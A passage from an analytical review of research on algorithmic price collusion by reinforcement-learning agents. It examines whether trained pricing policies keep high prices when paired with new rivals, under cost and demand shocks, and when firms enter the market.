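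Most of this would not be visible in profits. An index of 0.22 corresponds to a price of about 1.57, which earns 0.40 a round against the monopoly-price rival. The most an agent could earn against that rival is 0.41.

### A rival that cooperates until someone undercuts it

The third scripted rival plays a strategy called grim trigger. It charges a high price until the other firm undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. An agent facing this rival earns more by keeping its own price high. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that always charges 1.925 earns a discounted total of about 6.75. One that cuts its price to 1.66 earns 0.412 once and the competitive profit of 0.223 in every later round, for a discounted total of about 4.65.

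This test has to start from a cooperative state. The rival responds to last round's prices, and in the first round those are the prices the experimenter entered as the starting state. If the experimenter draws them at random, the trained agent will usually appear to have undercut already. For example, if any price below the monopoly price counts as undercutting, 13 of the 15 grid prices will trigger punishment. The rival then charges the competitive price from the first round onwards, just as the scripted rival that always charges that price does. The agent would face the same prices from both, so identical behaviour towards them would not show whether it could tell a punisher from a rival that never reacts.

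Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore started both firms at the cooperative price and let them play for 50 rounds. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut the rival and permanently ended the cooperation. To check whether their shorter training caused this, the researchers also trained a few pairs with the original stopping rule of Calvano and his colleagues. Four of the five agents they report from those pairs also undercut the rival and ended the cooperation.

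The researchers take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. I think the 77% on its own is weaker evidence than it looks. Until someone undercuts, a grim trigger behaves exactly like a rival that always charges the monopoly price, which a profit-seeking agent should undercut in every round. Cutting to 1.66 against such a rival is worth about 8.23 in total. An agent that could not tell the two apart would do best to undercut unless it put the chance of a grim trigger at about 41% or more. A sensible agent might therefore undercut and end up worse off, although one that had learned from a training partner's retaliation ought to expect punishment.

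The other reason is that an agent can undercut by accident. Training partners settled at about 1.775 on average. If the cooperative price in the test is close to the monopoly price of 1.925, an agent that went back to its usual price would set off the punishment. This could happen even if the agent had learned only a habit of charging high prices.

Against the constant rivals, an agent with a high-price habit would not have dropped to 0.12 or 0.22, and a profit-seeking agent would have priced very differently against the two. Of the four accounts, the response table best fits the rematching and scripted-rival results together, because the agents' prices depend on the rival's price but show little relation to what would be profitable or what would keep prices high.

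An agent can learn to cooperate with a scripted rival. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a small language model learned to hold the monopoly price by training against a rival that copied the model's previous price. That model trained with the scripted rival from the start, whereas the Q-learning agents faced theirs only after their learning had ended.

### The same failure in other games

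Machine-learning researchers had seen this problem before anyone tested for it in pricing. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn together can overfit to each other, and proposed a measure of this overfitting called joint policy correlation.

The method is to run the same training several times with different random seeds and then let every first player play with every second player. The scores go into a square table. Those on the diagonal come from agents that trained together, and all the others come from strangers. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O is the average off it, the proportional loss is

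R = (D − O) / D

A loss of 0 means that agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners.

Lanctot and his co-authors calculated how much agents' scores fell when they played with strangers instead of their training partners, using several games in which agents move around a grid with a limited view. In laser tag, agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light. On the smallest map, where they could see nearly everything, training partners scored 30.44 together and strangers 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the hardest map, where they saw much less, the loss was 72%. The loss was 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and about 2% in one about finding a path. The researchers suggest there was no real loss in these two games because the agents didn't need to coordinate.

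That pattern fits pricing well, because an agent can charge the competitive price on its own, but a high price raises its profit only if the rival also charges a high price. Applying the same formula to the price index in the rematching experiment gives (0.669 − 0.134)/0.669, or 80%.

The percentage losses for pricing agents and laser-tag agents are on different scales, so they don't show that pricing agents overfit more. Lanctot and colleagues used raw scores, while the price index counts the competitive price as zero. In raw profit, two firms at a steady price of 1.775 each earn about 0.322, and two firms at 1.534 each earn about 0.248, a loss of only 23%. The size of the loss depends mostly on where the scale's zero is set, although strangers do worse than partners on either scale.

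The pre-registered experiment in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* suggests that part of an agent's loss against strangers may come from meeting any stranger at all. A gap between results with partners and results with strangers therefore does not prove that the agent has adapted to one particular partner.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training new agents against a mixture of other policies instead of a single partner. The loss fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest laser-tag map and from 72% to 15% on the hardest. The result shows that varied opponents during training can make a policy more robust, but the method does not help a fixed policy that has already been trained with one partner.

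### Deep learning agents

The pricing agents in both rematching experiments store their policies in tables. A table treats 1.74 and 1.78 as unrelated prices, so an agent learns nothing about one from experience with the other. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which tends to respond similarly to similar prices. An agent with a network might cope better with an unfamiliar rival, because a price it has never seen may be close to one it has. But the laser-tag agents also used deep learning, and they still overfitted to their partners.

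No published experiment appears to have settled the question by pairing fixed deep learning agents with new rivals in a pricing market. Frick's method comes close. He trained 100 pairs of agents with soft actor-critic, a deep learning algorithm that can choose any price in a range, then fixed their policies and forced one agent to cut its price. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. But each agent faced its own training partner, and Frick lists rematching agents as future work. His pairs also had an average profit index of only about 0.30, less than the 0.40 for random pricing, so the index alone would be a poor way to detect a collapse in their prices.

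*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave competing firms the same algorithm and left mixtures of algorithms to later research. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put an agent using DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, against one using PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, and found that the PPO agent tended to charge less and earn more. This compares two learning methods but leaves open whether an arrangement learned with one partner carries over to another.

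High prices alone would not show that a deep learning agent had passed a test against an unfamiliar rival. Frick reports that PPO agents reach a profit index above 0.80 within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally, without punishing rivals. Two such agents from different runs would probably keep their prices high when they first met, even though either could earn more by undercutting the other. A scripted rival that undercut the agent in every round would show whether it ever responds.

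## Why the policies fail with strangers, and which ones do not

Researchers can pair two fixed policies and trace where each of the 225 starting states leads, so they can see why the two fail together.

### How two tables fix the future

When two firms follow fixed policies, the pair of prices they charged last round, called the state, determines the pair they charge next. Each state therefore leads to exactly one next state, and the sequence eventually repeats. If the firms reach a state that leads to itself, called a fixed point, they charge those two prices forever. Otherwise they end up repeating a cycle of several states. Both fixed points and cycles are called attractors, and an attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

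A market with three prices is enough to show how two successful pairs can make an unsuccessful mixture. Call the prices Low (1.473), Middle (1.699) and High (1.925), which gives nine states. Both agents in pair A follow one rule, and both agents in pair B follow another:

| Last round's prices | Next price in pair A | Next price in pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both High | High | High |
| Both Middle | Low | High |
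| Both Low | High | Middle |
| Unequal | Low | Middle |

Each pair returns to High within two rounds from any of the nine states. If an experimenter forces one agent in pair A to charge Middle for a round, both agents charge Low in the next round and High in the one after. Pair B responds the same way, except that both agents charge Middle instead of Low.

When an agent from pair A faces one from pair B, the two stay at High if they start there. After any round with unequal prices, the agent from pair A charges Low and the agent from pair B charges Middle. Those prices are also unequal, so the agents repeat them in every later round. Starting with both firms at Low or both at Middle only delays this by a round or two. High is still a fixed point, but its basin has shrunk from nine states to one. The agents can't get back to High because each learned to return only after both firms charge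 a particular price, and that price is different for each agent.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same thing in real tables. They mapped all 400 states on their 20-price grid for two pairs of agents that had settled at the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every state. The other had several attractors, so a disturbance could leave it permanently at a different outcome. When the researchers matched an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, the new pair also had several possible outcomes, and the old high price was not among them. That price must still be a fixed point, but presumably no other state led to it, as in the three-price example.

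### Returning is easy

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced where each of their 1,024 trained pairs goes from every one of the 225 states. For 914 pairs (89%), all the states lead to a single attractor, so each such pair ends up at the same prices wherever it starts.

A forced price cut moves the pair to a different state. If every state leads back to the old prices, the pair will return to them whatever caused the disturbance, which changes what the forced price-cut test can show. Prices returned exactly to the old attractor in 99.2% of 5,120 such trials.

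To see how much of that comes from training, they repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers. Those pairs returned in 70.4% of trials. Even an arbitrary map tends to have one large basin when there are only 225 states and each leads to a single next state. The random pairs had 3.4 attractors on average, and the largest basin covered 77.5% of the states.

Trained pairs returned faster than random pairs, in about 5 rounds rather than about 14. They also returned to higher prices, with 94% of their returns ending above 0.3 on the price index, against 68% for random pairs. But random pairs still returned seven times out of ten despite being untrained, although readers of the original experiment often take the return as a sign that the agents forgive and resume cooperation.

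As a second check, the researchers forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both prices returned to their earlier levels. This looked much like the response to a price cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars in this market. They also found that agents sometimes settle at outcomes worse for the firms than ordinary competition and then penalise departures from those too, which would serve no purpose in a scheme for protecting profits.

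None of this rules out punishment, though. Pair A in the three-price example also has a single attractor covering every state, and its agents charge Low after any round with unequal prices, so they would respond to a rise above High exactly as they do to a cut. Yet with the baseline demand formula and a discount factor of 0.95, neither agent can gain by departing from its rule. An agent that charges Middle for a round earns 0.410 instead of 0.337, but the following round at Low brings only 0.223, and the loss outweighs the gain. Pair A therefore punishes cuts effectively even though its response doesn't depend on the direction of the change. To find out whether a trained pair also punishes cuts effectively, an experimenter has to calculate what an agent could earn by deviating.

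### What the best deviation earns

The usual test covers only one deviation, in which the agent cuts its price once and then returns to its old policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that this deviation is unprofitable in 92% of their pairs. The agent gains 0.035 on average in the round of the cut and loses a discounted 0.208 in later rounds.

Part of an agent's loss after a forced price cut comes from returning to its own table, which lowers its price along with the rival's. An agent exploiting its partner would not return to its old policy. The researchers therefore held the partner's 225 responses fixed and computed the most profitable plan against them, allowing any number of cuts in any order. This plan earned an average of 17.5% more than the agent's actual play, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing the best possible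 plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

Plain undercutting could not produce a gain of 17.5% in a typical pair. If both firms charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322 a round. An agent that undercut a passive partner in every round would earn at most about 0.353, or 10% more. To gain 17.5%, it would have to steer its partner to prices above 1.775 and undercut it there. The partner's table evidently contains high prices in states the pair never visits, and a clever opponent could exploit them. The 17.5% is an average, however, and it includes agents that had the worse half of an unequal arrangement and could gain more easily.

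The original 2020 experiment reported that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their own figure differs because it measures something else. As they read it, the 0.2% is how much an agent could gain by changing one price, in the states the pair actually visits, and then carrying on as before. Their own figure also counts what an agent could gain by changing its whole plan.

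Training length may matter too. The agents trained for a fixed two million rounds, with the market reset to random prices every 10,000. In five further pairs trained without resets and with the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but this suggests that longer training narrows the gap but leaves much of it.

The best plan is a demanding standard because no learning agent computes it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) used an ordinary Q-learning agent instead. He held one trained agent's policy fixed and returned its partner to full random exploration. The retrained agent found a more profitable policy than its original one. Retraining made no difference against a rival that always charged the competitive price. Q-learning can therefore find the extra profit, although it did not do so in the original training.

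The table is large enough to hold a proper punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same 225-state format. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and a cooperative price otherwise. The other has the same trigger but never returns to the cooperative price. It can do this because its own last price is part of the state, so once it has charged the competitive price, it keeps charging it. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five rounds, the first policy punished for exactly five rounds and the second punished forever. Plots of both tables show clean bands of high and low prices, while plots of the learned tables look like random speckle except in the few states the pair of agents uses.

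This result is consistent with the response table in section 2. The policy works in the states that arise when it plays its partner, but its entries for other states don't form a strategy that would protect a high price against a rival that keeps undercutting it.

### Why the unused entries are so poor

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute both failures, with strangers and against the best deviation, to the decline in exploration during training. Early on, random choices lead the agents to visit states throughout the table. Later, the agents mostly charge the prices they currently prefer, so nearly all updates go to a few states around the pair's usual prices. The other entries keep the values they had when the random choices stopped.

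Those old values are misleading even for states the agent visited many times. An agent that tried a price cut early in training did so against a rival choosing mostly at random, so what it learned may be wrong for the rival's finished policy. Once the rival's policy has settled, the agent rarely tries a cut, let alone several in a row. The researchers suggest calling the result a self-confirming equilibrium, because each agent's expectations are correct for the rounds it experiences and untested elsewhere.

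If poor training of unused entries is the problem, a larger table should make it worse. The researchers divided the same price range into finer grids and trained 1,024 new pairs on each, still for two million rounds. The last two columns give the number of rounds available per cell (two million divided by the number of cells) and the price index the researchers found.

| Prices on the grid | States | Cells in each agent's table | Rounds per cell | Average price index |
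|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 225 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The index falls as predicted, and the spread between pairs shrinks from a standard deviation of 0.13 on the 15-price grid to less than 0.003 on the two finest grids. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that prices stay above the competitive level even on a grid of 200 prices.

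### How much comes from the starting values

A simpler explanation for that last result may be that the agents' prices still reflect their starting values. An agent using the usual starting values charges about 0.24 on the price index. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, gives the exact price as 1.58271, which hardly changes on a finer grid. An agent that updates one cell per round can reach at most a quarter of the finest grid's 8 million cells in two million rounds, so most of its table must still hold starting values. The agents charge almost exactly the price those values produce. The tiny spread between pairs also fits this explanation, since all the pairs would have started from the same table.

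This inference assumes that the grid experiment used the usual starting values. If it is right, the 0.23 at 200 prices is the price the agents began with, not a remnant of collusion.

The same reason might explain why strangers charge near-competitive prices, although it doesn't fit the numbers well. When an agent meets a new rival, it lands in states its old partner rarely produced. If training barely changed the entries for those states, the agent would charge something close to its starting price. But strangers on the 15-price grid charge less than untrained agents would, so something in training must have lowered the unused entries.

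The experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues count more strongly against this explanation. They used the same kind of starting table on a much wider grid, which changes the best price against a random rival. The demand formula implies that two untrained agents would earn a profit index of about 0.76 in the lowest-cost market, where a unit costs 1.0, and about 0.21 in the highest-cost market, where it costs 1.7. Trained agents that met as strangers earned roughly competitive profits, so in the lowest-cost market they did far worse than untrained agents would have.

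The starting values probably explain the prices on the finest grids, but only part of what happens between strangers. An experimenter could settle this by repeating the rematching with agents that began from different tables.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argue that these agents really collude. They call collusion genuine when agents keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, and spurious when agents have missed a chance to earn more. They accept that spurious collusion exists and propose a way to tell the two apart. An agent that has learned genuine collusion should price high only where collusion could be worthwhile.

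To test this, they used a market in which the two products are identical, each unit costs 1, and every buyer will pay up to 2. They compared two ways of exploring. In one, the agents try prices at random, as in the 2020 experiment. In the other, called optimistic initialisation, the agents never choose at random, but every entry in the table starts far too high. Any price an agent tries then does worse than its entry predicted, so the agent moves on to another.

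Agents with no memory of past prices cannot retaliate, so they should compete. Those that explored at random did compete, nearly always settling at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, but the optimistic agents settled at much higher prices. The same difference appeared when the agents could see the last round's prices but gave almost no weight to future profit. As the researchers increased that weight for the random explorers, prices rose until profits passed 80% of the monopoly level. Only the random explorers that gave future profit a high weight also responded to a forced price cut in a way that made the cut unprofitable.

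The learning method raises prices only when retaliation is possible and future profit matters, which is good reason to think that the high prices in the baseline market are not just an accident of learning. But this evidence is about the learning method, and it doesn't show whether a finished policy would stop a rival that looked for the best way to exploit it. The 17.5% gain suggests that most would not.

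Calvano and colleagues reply that punishing price rises is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger, the standard textbook punishment, also responds to any departure from the agreed price, up or down. Epivent and Lambin themselves grant that such behaviour is admissible in equilibrium, and Pair A shows that the reply is logically correct. Calvano and colleagues still find it puzzling that agents learn by trial and error to punish a rival for charging more.

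*Artificial Collusion* goes further and denies that the drop and recovery in prices show an equilibrium of any kind. Its counterexample uses only two prices, Low and High. Both firms charge Low after a round in which only Firm 1 charged Low, and High after any other round.

Suppose an experimenter forces firm 1 to charge Low for one round. Both firms charge Low in the next round and return to High in the one after. Firm 1 gains about 0.030 in the first round and loses about 0.115 in the second, so the cut doesn't pay at any discount factor above 0.27. People read this pattern as punishment, but firm 1's policy never responds to a cut by firm 2. Firm 2 could charge Low forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.337, while firm 1 went on charging High.

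Forcing firm 2's price down as well would have revealed the problem, so the example is a weaker objection to a test that cuts each firm's price in turn. Den Boer and his co-authors argue that a convincing test should also include lasting price changes in both directions. Calculating the best plan goes further, because it covers every possible deviation against a fixed partner.

The two-price market allows only 16 policies, so den Boer and his co-authors could check which ones agents learn. In 41% of 1,000 runs, both agents learned win-stay lose-shift, which charges High after the firms charge the same price and Low after they charge different prices. This is a real punishment scheme, and pair A uses a three-price version. In about 53% of runs, the two policies were not best responses to each other. Yet both firms charged High about 75% of the time, which means many of the high prices came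 from policies that were not in equilibrium.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) offers more support for the view that the collusion is genuine. It also uses a market simple enough that the policies can be read, and reports that Q-learning agents learn to punish price cuts and that the most successful ones learn win-stay lose-shift. Lambin, by contrast, attributes the high prices to the agents learning at the same time and calls the apparent punishments spurious.

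The size of the table may explain part of the disagreement. With two prices, each agent has eight cells to fill, and a large share of pairs learn a scheme that deters undercutting. With 15 prices there are 3,375 cells, and almost no pairs learn one. A small table would also give strangers a better chance of colluding, because two agents that have both learned win-stay lose-shift will return to High whether or not they trained together. In the two-price runs, 43% of individual agents learned it, so if rivals from separate runs met at random, both would have it about 18% of the time, less than half the rate among training partners.

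### Agents that cannot see their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues found an exception in agents that see only their own last price. They reasoned that agents overfit to their partners because they have so much information to react to. Limiting agents to their own last price cuts the table from 400 rows to 20.

These agents kept almost exactly the same profits with strangers at every cost level, even when the pair started from random prices. In the researchers' maps, a pair of strangers now typically had a single outcome, although short price cycles were more common than before.

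If an agent's next price depends only on its own last price, its starting price determines all its future prices. A new rival can change the agent's sales and profits but not its prices. If training has produced a high price that the agent returns to from any starting price, it will return to that price against any rival, including one that undercuts it in every round.

A policy of this kind can still look as if it punishes undercutting. Courthoud trained agents that saw only their own last price, with five prices to choose from and stronger competition than in the baseline market. Over 100 runs, prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When he forced one agent to cut its price, the rival didn't react because it couldn't see the cut. The agent that had been forced to cut then lowered its price further, earned less for a few rounds, and raised its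 price again, so the apparent punishment came from its own policy.

This arrangement survives training because an agent values a price cut by adding that round's profit to the best entry in the table row for the cut price. The best entry in that row is for a still lower price, with poor profits, so the agent gives the cut a low value. It could earn more in every round by repeating the same moderate cut, but to discover this it would have to depart from the highest-valued choice in its table twice in a row. Late in training, when perhaps one choice in a hundred is random, two random choices in a row occur about once in 10,000 rounds, and most of those would involve the wrong prices.

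Courthoud points out that this meets a common definition of collusion, since a firm that abandons the high price ends up worse off. But it does nothing to discourage the rival. When he retrained one of these agents while keeping its partner's policy fixed, the retrained agent learned to exploit the partner's high price.

Of the four accounts, the high-price habit fits best, and another result from Eschenbaum and colleagues is consistent with it. When the own-price agents kept updating their policies in the new pairing, they did worse than with their fixed policies, as one would expect if the habit wears off where undercutting is profitable.

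The habit also isn't always one of charging high prices. The own-price agents learned to earn high profits only in the markets with higher costs. In the other markets they learned to earn low profits, and did so just as consistently against strangers. Cost itself is unlikely to be the reason, because quality rises with cost and the available profits stay the same. But the monopoly price is near the top of the shared price grid when a unit costs 1.7, and well below the top when it costs 1.0. Courthoud's agents learned high prices at a cost of 1 on a different grid, which also suggests that the choice of available prices matters more than the cost.

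The starting table does not explain the high profits either. In the most expensive market, two untrained agents would score only about 0.21 on the profit index.

### Firms that share a design or a supplier

Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude from this exception that competition authorities should look for coordination in how firms design their agents. If firms can't rely on separately trained agents to collude when they meet, they could still agree on a design, such as one in which no agent sees its rivals' prices. Each firm would then train its own agent in private, and the high prices would carry over to the market. The agreement need not be explicit, because pricing specialists at competing firms may know each other's work, and an industry may come to share a view of the best design.

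Sharing a learning method is not enough, however. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents whose training differed only in its random events, and these agents still lost 80% of the price index. In the own-price experiments, the policies carried over because a particular restriction on what the agents could see left nothing for separate runs to differ on.

Differences in settings make high prices harder to reach even during training. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, observe that earlier studies gave both agents the same learning rate and exploration schedule, though real competitors would have no particular reason to choose matching ones. When the settings differed, the agents seldom all earned more than competitive profits. Grondin and colleagues write that firms could restore these higher profits by agreeing on the settings or by using the same pretrained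 algorithm from an outside supplier. They add that, according to a brief from the US Federal Trade Commission, existing rules already cover both.

A common supplier could not only align the settings but also train two agents together and sell one to each firm. Each agent would then face the rival it trained with, so everything it had learned about that rival would still apply.

Selling both firms a copy of one agent is a less certain route to collusion. Two copies that start from equal prices see the same state and make the same choice, so their prices stay equal and only 15 of the 225 states can occur. If the agent had learned to match its partner at 1.78, its copies would hold 1.78 too. But in the original 2020 experiment, fewer than half of the pairs settled at one common price. If an agent learned to charge 1.85 while its partner charged 1.70, there is no reason to expect it to respond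 sensibly when its rival also charges 1.85. Neither of the rematching experiments paired a policy with its own copy, so nobody knows how often copies would collude.

The own-price design also has a weakness. A firm that knows its rival's software can't respond to price cuts has a strong incentive to install software that undercuts it. This is the usual temptation to cheat on a cartel, except that the firm would cheat by changing its software rather than its price. A shared design could therefore last only as long as each firm trusted the others to keep using it or could check that they did.

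## Changed costs, demand shocks and new entrants

A firm that trains its pricing agent offline has to guess both its competitor's costs and its competitor's software. Only one published experiment appears to have tested fixed policies in a market where costs differ from those in training. Eschenbaum and colleagues had trained pairs of agents at eight cost levels from 1.0 to 1.7, with both agents in a pair having the same cost. For the test, they switched off learning and paired agents from different cost levels, with each agent keeping its own cost.

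### A rival with different costs

As in training, each product's quality was always its cost plus 1. Demand in the logit formula depends on quality minus price, so a firm that adds 0.3 to its cost, quality and price sells as much as before at the same margin. The competitive price is 1.473 for a firm with a cost of 1.0 and 2.173 for one with a cost of 1.7, and each earns 0.223 when both charge those prices.

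Without this adjustment, the profits would be hard to interpret. Suppose the rival's cost rose from 1.0 to 1.7 while both products kept a quality of 2. Competitive prices would then be about 1.69 for the unchanged firm and 2.00 for its rival. The unchanged firm would earn about 0.44, nearly twice as much as before, even without collusion.

The adjustment also makes the agent's task easy. Suppose the agent learned to keep charging 1.78 when its partner charged 1.78, and the new rival's cost is 0.3 higher. The agent can keep its own price and only needs to respond to the rival's 2.08 as it used to respond to 1.78. A person could work this out quickly, but a Q-table stores the values for each state in a separate row, so the agent can't apply what it learned about 1.78 to 2.08.

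The profit index fell by 72% on average over the first 1,000 rounds. It had averaged about 0.80 in training, so about 0.22 remained. (The 80% fall that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found is on the price index, so the two percentages do not show which change did more harm.)

The collapse was worst among pairs with nearly equal costs, which earned close to competitive profits. Pairs with very different costs kept more of the gain from collusion. If the cost change had caused the collapse, those pairs should have lost more.

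The likely reason is that the test changes two things at once, because an agent from a market with a different cost level is also a new rival. Meeting a new rival with the same cost had already brought profits down to roughly the competitive level, so there was almost no collusive profit left for a small cost difference to remove. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) accurately describes the work as showing that collusion breaks down when firms take policies from the training environment to the market, but the new rival seems to account for most of the breakdown.

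The higher profits at large cost differences need not be leftover collusion either. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that they came mainly from the low-cost firm, which did much better than its rival. The profit index averages over both firms, so it can be high when one firm exploits the other. If the high-cost firm stayed at its monopoly price while the low-cost firm undercut it as profitably as possible, the high-cost firm would earn about 0.20 and the low-cost firm about 0.41. Their average profit index would be 0.72, about as high as some of the training results.

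The low-cost firm's advantage must come from something the agents learned, not from the starting values of their Q-tables. At costs of 1.0 and 1.7, two untrained agents would give the high-cost firm the advantage, with a profit index of about 0.92, compared with −0.13 for the low-cost firm. Nobody has traced through the tables how learning reversed this.

The response table account fits best of the four, because the agents did not shift their old arrangement along the price grid. The shift would have been simple, and agents seeking collusion would have tried it.

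### A trained pair cannot notice the shock

If a test keeps the training partners together and changes only their costs, its result is certain in advance for fixed policies of the usual kind, because the agents see only last round's prices. A pair that has settled at 1.78 will stay there whatever happens to costs or demand.

The index would change all the same, because the benchmarks move. The table gives the price index of a pair that stays at 1.78 after both firms' costs change, with quality held at 2:

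| Cost of both firms | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index at 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.85 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.68 |
| 1.3 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 0.16 |

Neither agent changed its price, but an experimenter who looked only at the index would conclude that collusion had collapsed after the cost increase and strengthened after the cost cut. An experimenter can learn about a fixed policy from a shock only if the shock changes the policy's state, either directly or through a rival that reacts to the shock.

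### Agents that trained with the variation

Most evidence cited to show that algorithmic collusion withstands changing markets comes from experiments that train new agents in each altered market, instead of testing agents already trained in another. In 2020, for example, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues altered their baseline market in several ways and trained new agents from scratch each time.

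In one version, one firm's cost stayed at 1 while the other's was lower, and quality did not change. The profit index fell gradually as the gap grew, from 0.85 with equal costs to 0.71 when the second firm's cost was 0.25. The less efficient firm took a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion. This partly explains the lower index, since maximising joint profit would require the efficient firm to expand at the other's expense.

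In another version, demand was random. Each round, the appeal of buying nothing, a₀, took one of three values with equal probability. These were −0.15, 0 and 0.15 in a milder variant and −0.25, 0 and 0.25 in a harsher one. At a price of 1.78, each firm's sales would vary between about 0.36 and 0.45 in the milder variant and between about 0.32 and 0.46 in the harsher one. The agents did not see a₀ before setting their prices, and shocks were independent across rounds. The profit index averaged 0.80 in the milder variant and 0.70 in the harsher one.

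Adding sellers reduced the profit index more, to an average of 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of the fall comes from the size of each agent's table, which has 3,375 cells with two firms, about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. The researchers did not at first lengthen exploration to match, so the average number of random visits per cell fell from about 20 with two firms to only one or so with three. With more exploration, the three-firm index rose to nearly 0.75. Punishments also tended to be longer and harsher with three firms than with two. Calvano and colleagues note that older laboratory experiments with people often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more, although later experiments were less clear-cut.

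Collusion suffered most when an outside firm repeatedly entered and left the market. In each round, the outsider entered if absent, or left if present, with a probability of 0.1% or 0.01%, so it stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The researchers tested this with one permanent firm and with two. The profit index fell below 0.60, and both policies were best responses to each other in the states the firms visited in fewer than 10% of runs. Punishments were mild enough that undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

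These agents had plenty of practice with entry. The outsider entered about 500 times in a million rounds at the higher probability and about 50 times at the lower one. Each agent's state also recorded whether the outsider had been active, so the agent could learn separate prices for each case.

Calvano and colleagues write in their abstract that their finding is robust to cost and demand asymmetries, the number of players and various forms of uncertainty. This is true of the training process, which produces high prices in many different markets. The experiments do not show that a finished policy would survive unfamiliar conditions, because nothing in the test market was new to the agents. The results are consistent with the view that the training process pursues profit, but they do not show which of the four accounts describes the policy it produces.

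### A third price with no row in the table

Fixed policies are hard to test against a new entrant because a table trained in a duopoly has a row for every pair of prices, while a market with three sellers has three prices. The experimenter has to decide what the incumbents see, and that decision can determine the result.

The three-price market used earlier to explain why strangers fail also shows this. After unequal prices, the agents in pair A charge Low, and they return to High once both have charged Low. Pair B does the same with Middle. After each pair has settled at High, a third firm enters its market and charges Low in every round.

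The simplest choice is to hide the entrant from the incumbents. Each incumbent still sees only its own price and the other incumbent's, so both pairs stay at High forever and lose most of their customers.

A second possibility is to show each incumbent its own price and its rivals' lowest price. After the first round with the entrant, an agent in pair A sees High and Low, which are unequal, so it charges Low. In the next round it sees Low and Low, so it returns to High, and the pair alternates between the two prices for as long as the entrant stays. An agent in pair B also sees unequal prices at first but responds with Middle. Middle and Low are unequal too, so pair B stays at Middle. Showing the average of the rivals' prices instead would create a further problem, because an average can fall between the prices on the grid.

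The experimenter could also enlarge the table to cover all three prices. If the new rows held the usual starting values, which are calculated as if rivals choose at random, Low would have the highest value, at about 0.23 a round, compared with 0.20 for Middle and 0.13 for High. Both pairs would therefore drop to Low as soon as the entrant appeared and stay there.

| What each incumbent sees | Pair A after entry | Pair B after entry |
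|---|---|---|
| Its own price and the other incumbent's | High forever | High forever |
| Its own price and the lowest rival price | Low and High in turn | Middle forever |
| All three prices, with untrained new rows | Low forever | Low forever |

The pairs' policies are the same in every row and only the experimenter's choice differs, so it would be wrong to read the first row's prices as loyalty to the cartel or the last row's as a price war against the newcomer.

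Average profits would also be misleading. If the incumbents ignore the entrant and stay at High, each earns about 0.105 a round, down from 0.337 and below the 0.120 each would earn if all three firms competed. The entrant earns about 0.326. With the competitive and monopoly benchmarks recalculated for three firms, the average profit index is still 0.45, which looks like moderate collusion even though the incumbents would be better off under competition.

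Calvano and colleagues avoided the obstacle by including the outside firm in the table from the start. The two permanent firms can charge 225 pairs of prices, and for each pair the outsider has 16 possible values, its 15 prices and a marker for absence, which makes 3,600 states. If an agent trained with this table but never met the outsider, the rows needed for an entry test would still hold their starting values.

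### Why booms strain collusion

In 1986 the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that when firms can see demand shocks coming, collusion is hardest to sustain while demand is high. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom captures an unusually large market, but its punishment is no larger than usual because it comes later, when demand will on average be lower.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, used this theory to test Q-learning agents. Two firms with no costs sell identical products. At price p, the market buys θ − p units, where θ is 6 in a slump and 10 in a boom, each with probability one half. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, and the firms split them if prices are equal. If both firms charge the monopoly price, which is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom, each earns 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom.

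The theory gives exact limits if any cut leads to competitive pricing, and therefore zero profit, forever. At monopoly prices, a firm earns (4.5 + 12.5)/2 = 8.5 a round on average. Undercutting slightly in a boom wins the whole profit of 25 instead of 12.5, a gain of 12.5. With a discount factor of δ, the profit it gives up in later rounds is worth 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ). The firm resists the temptation if

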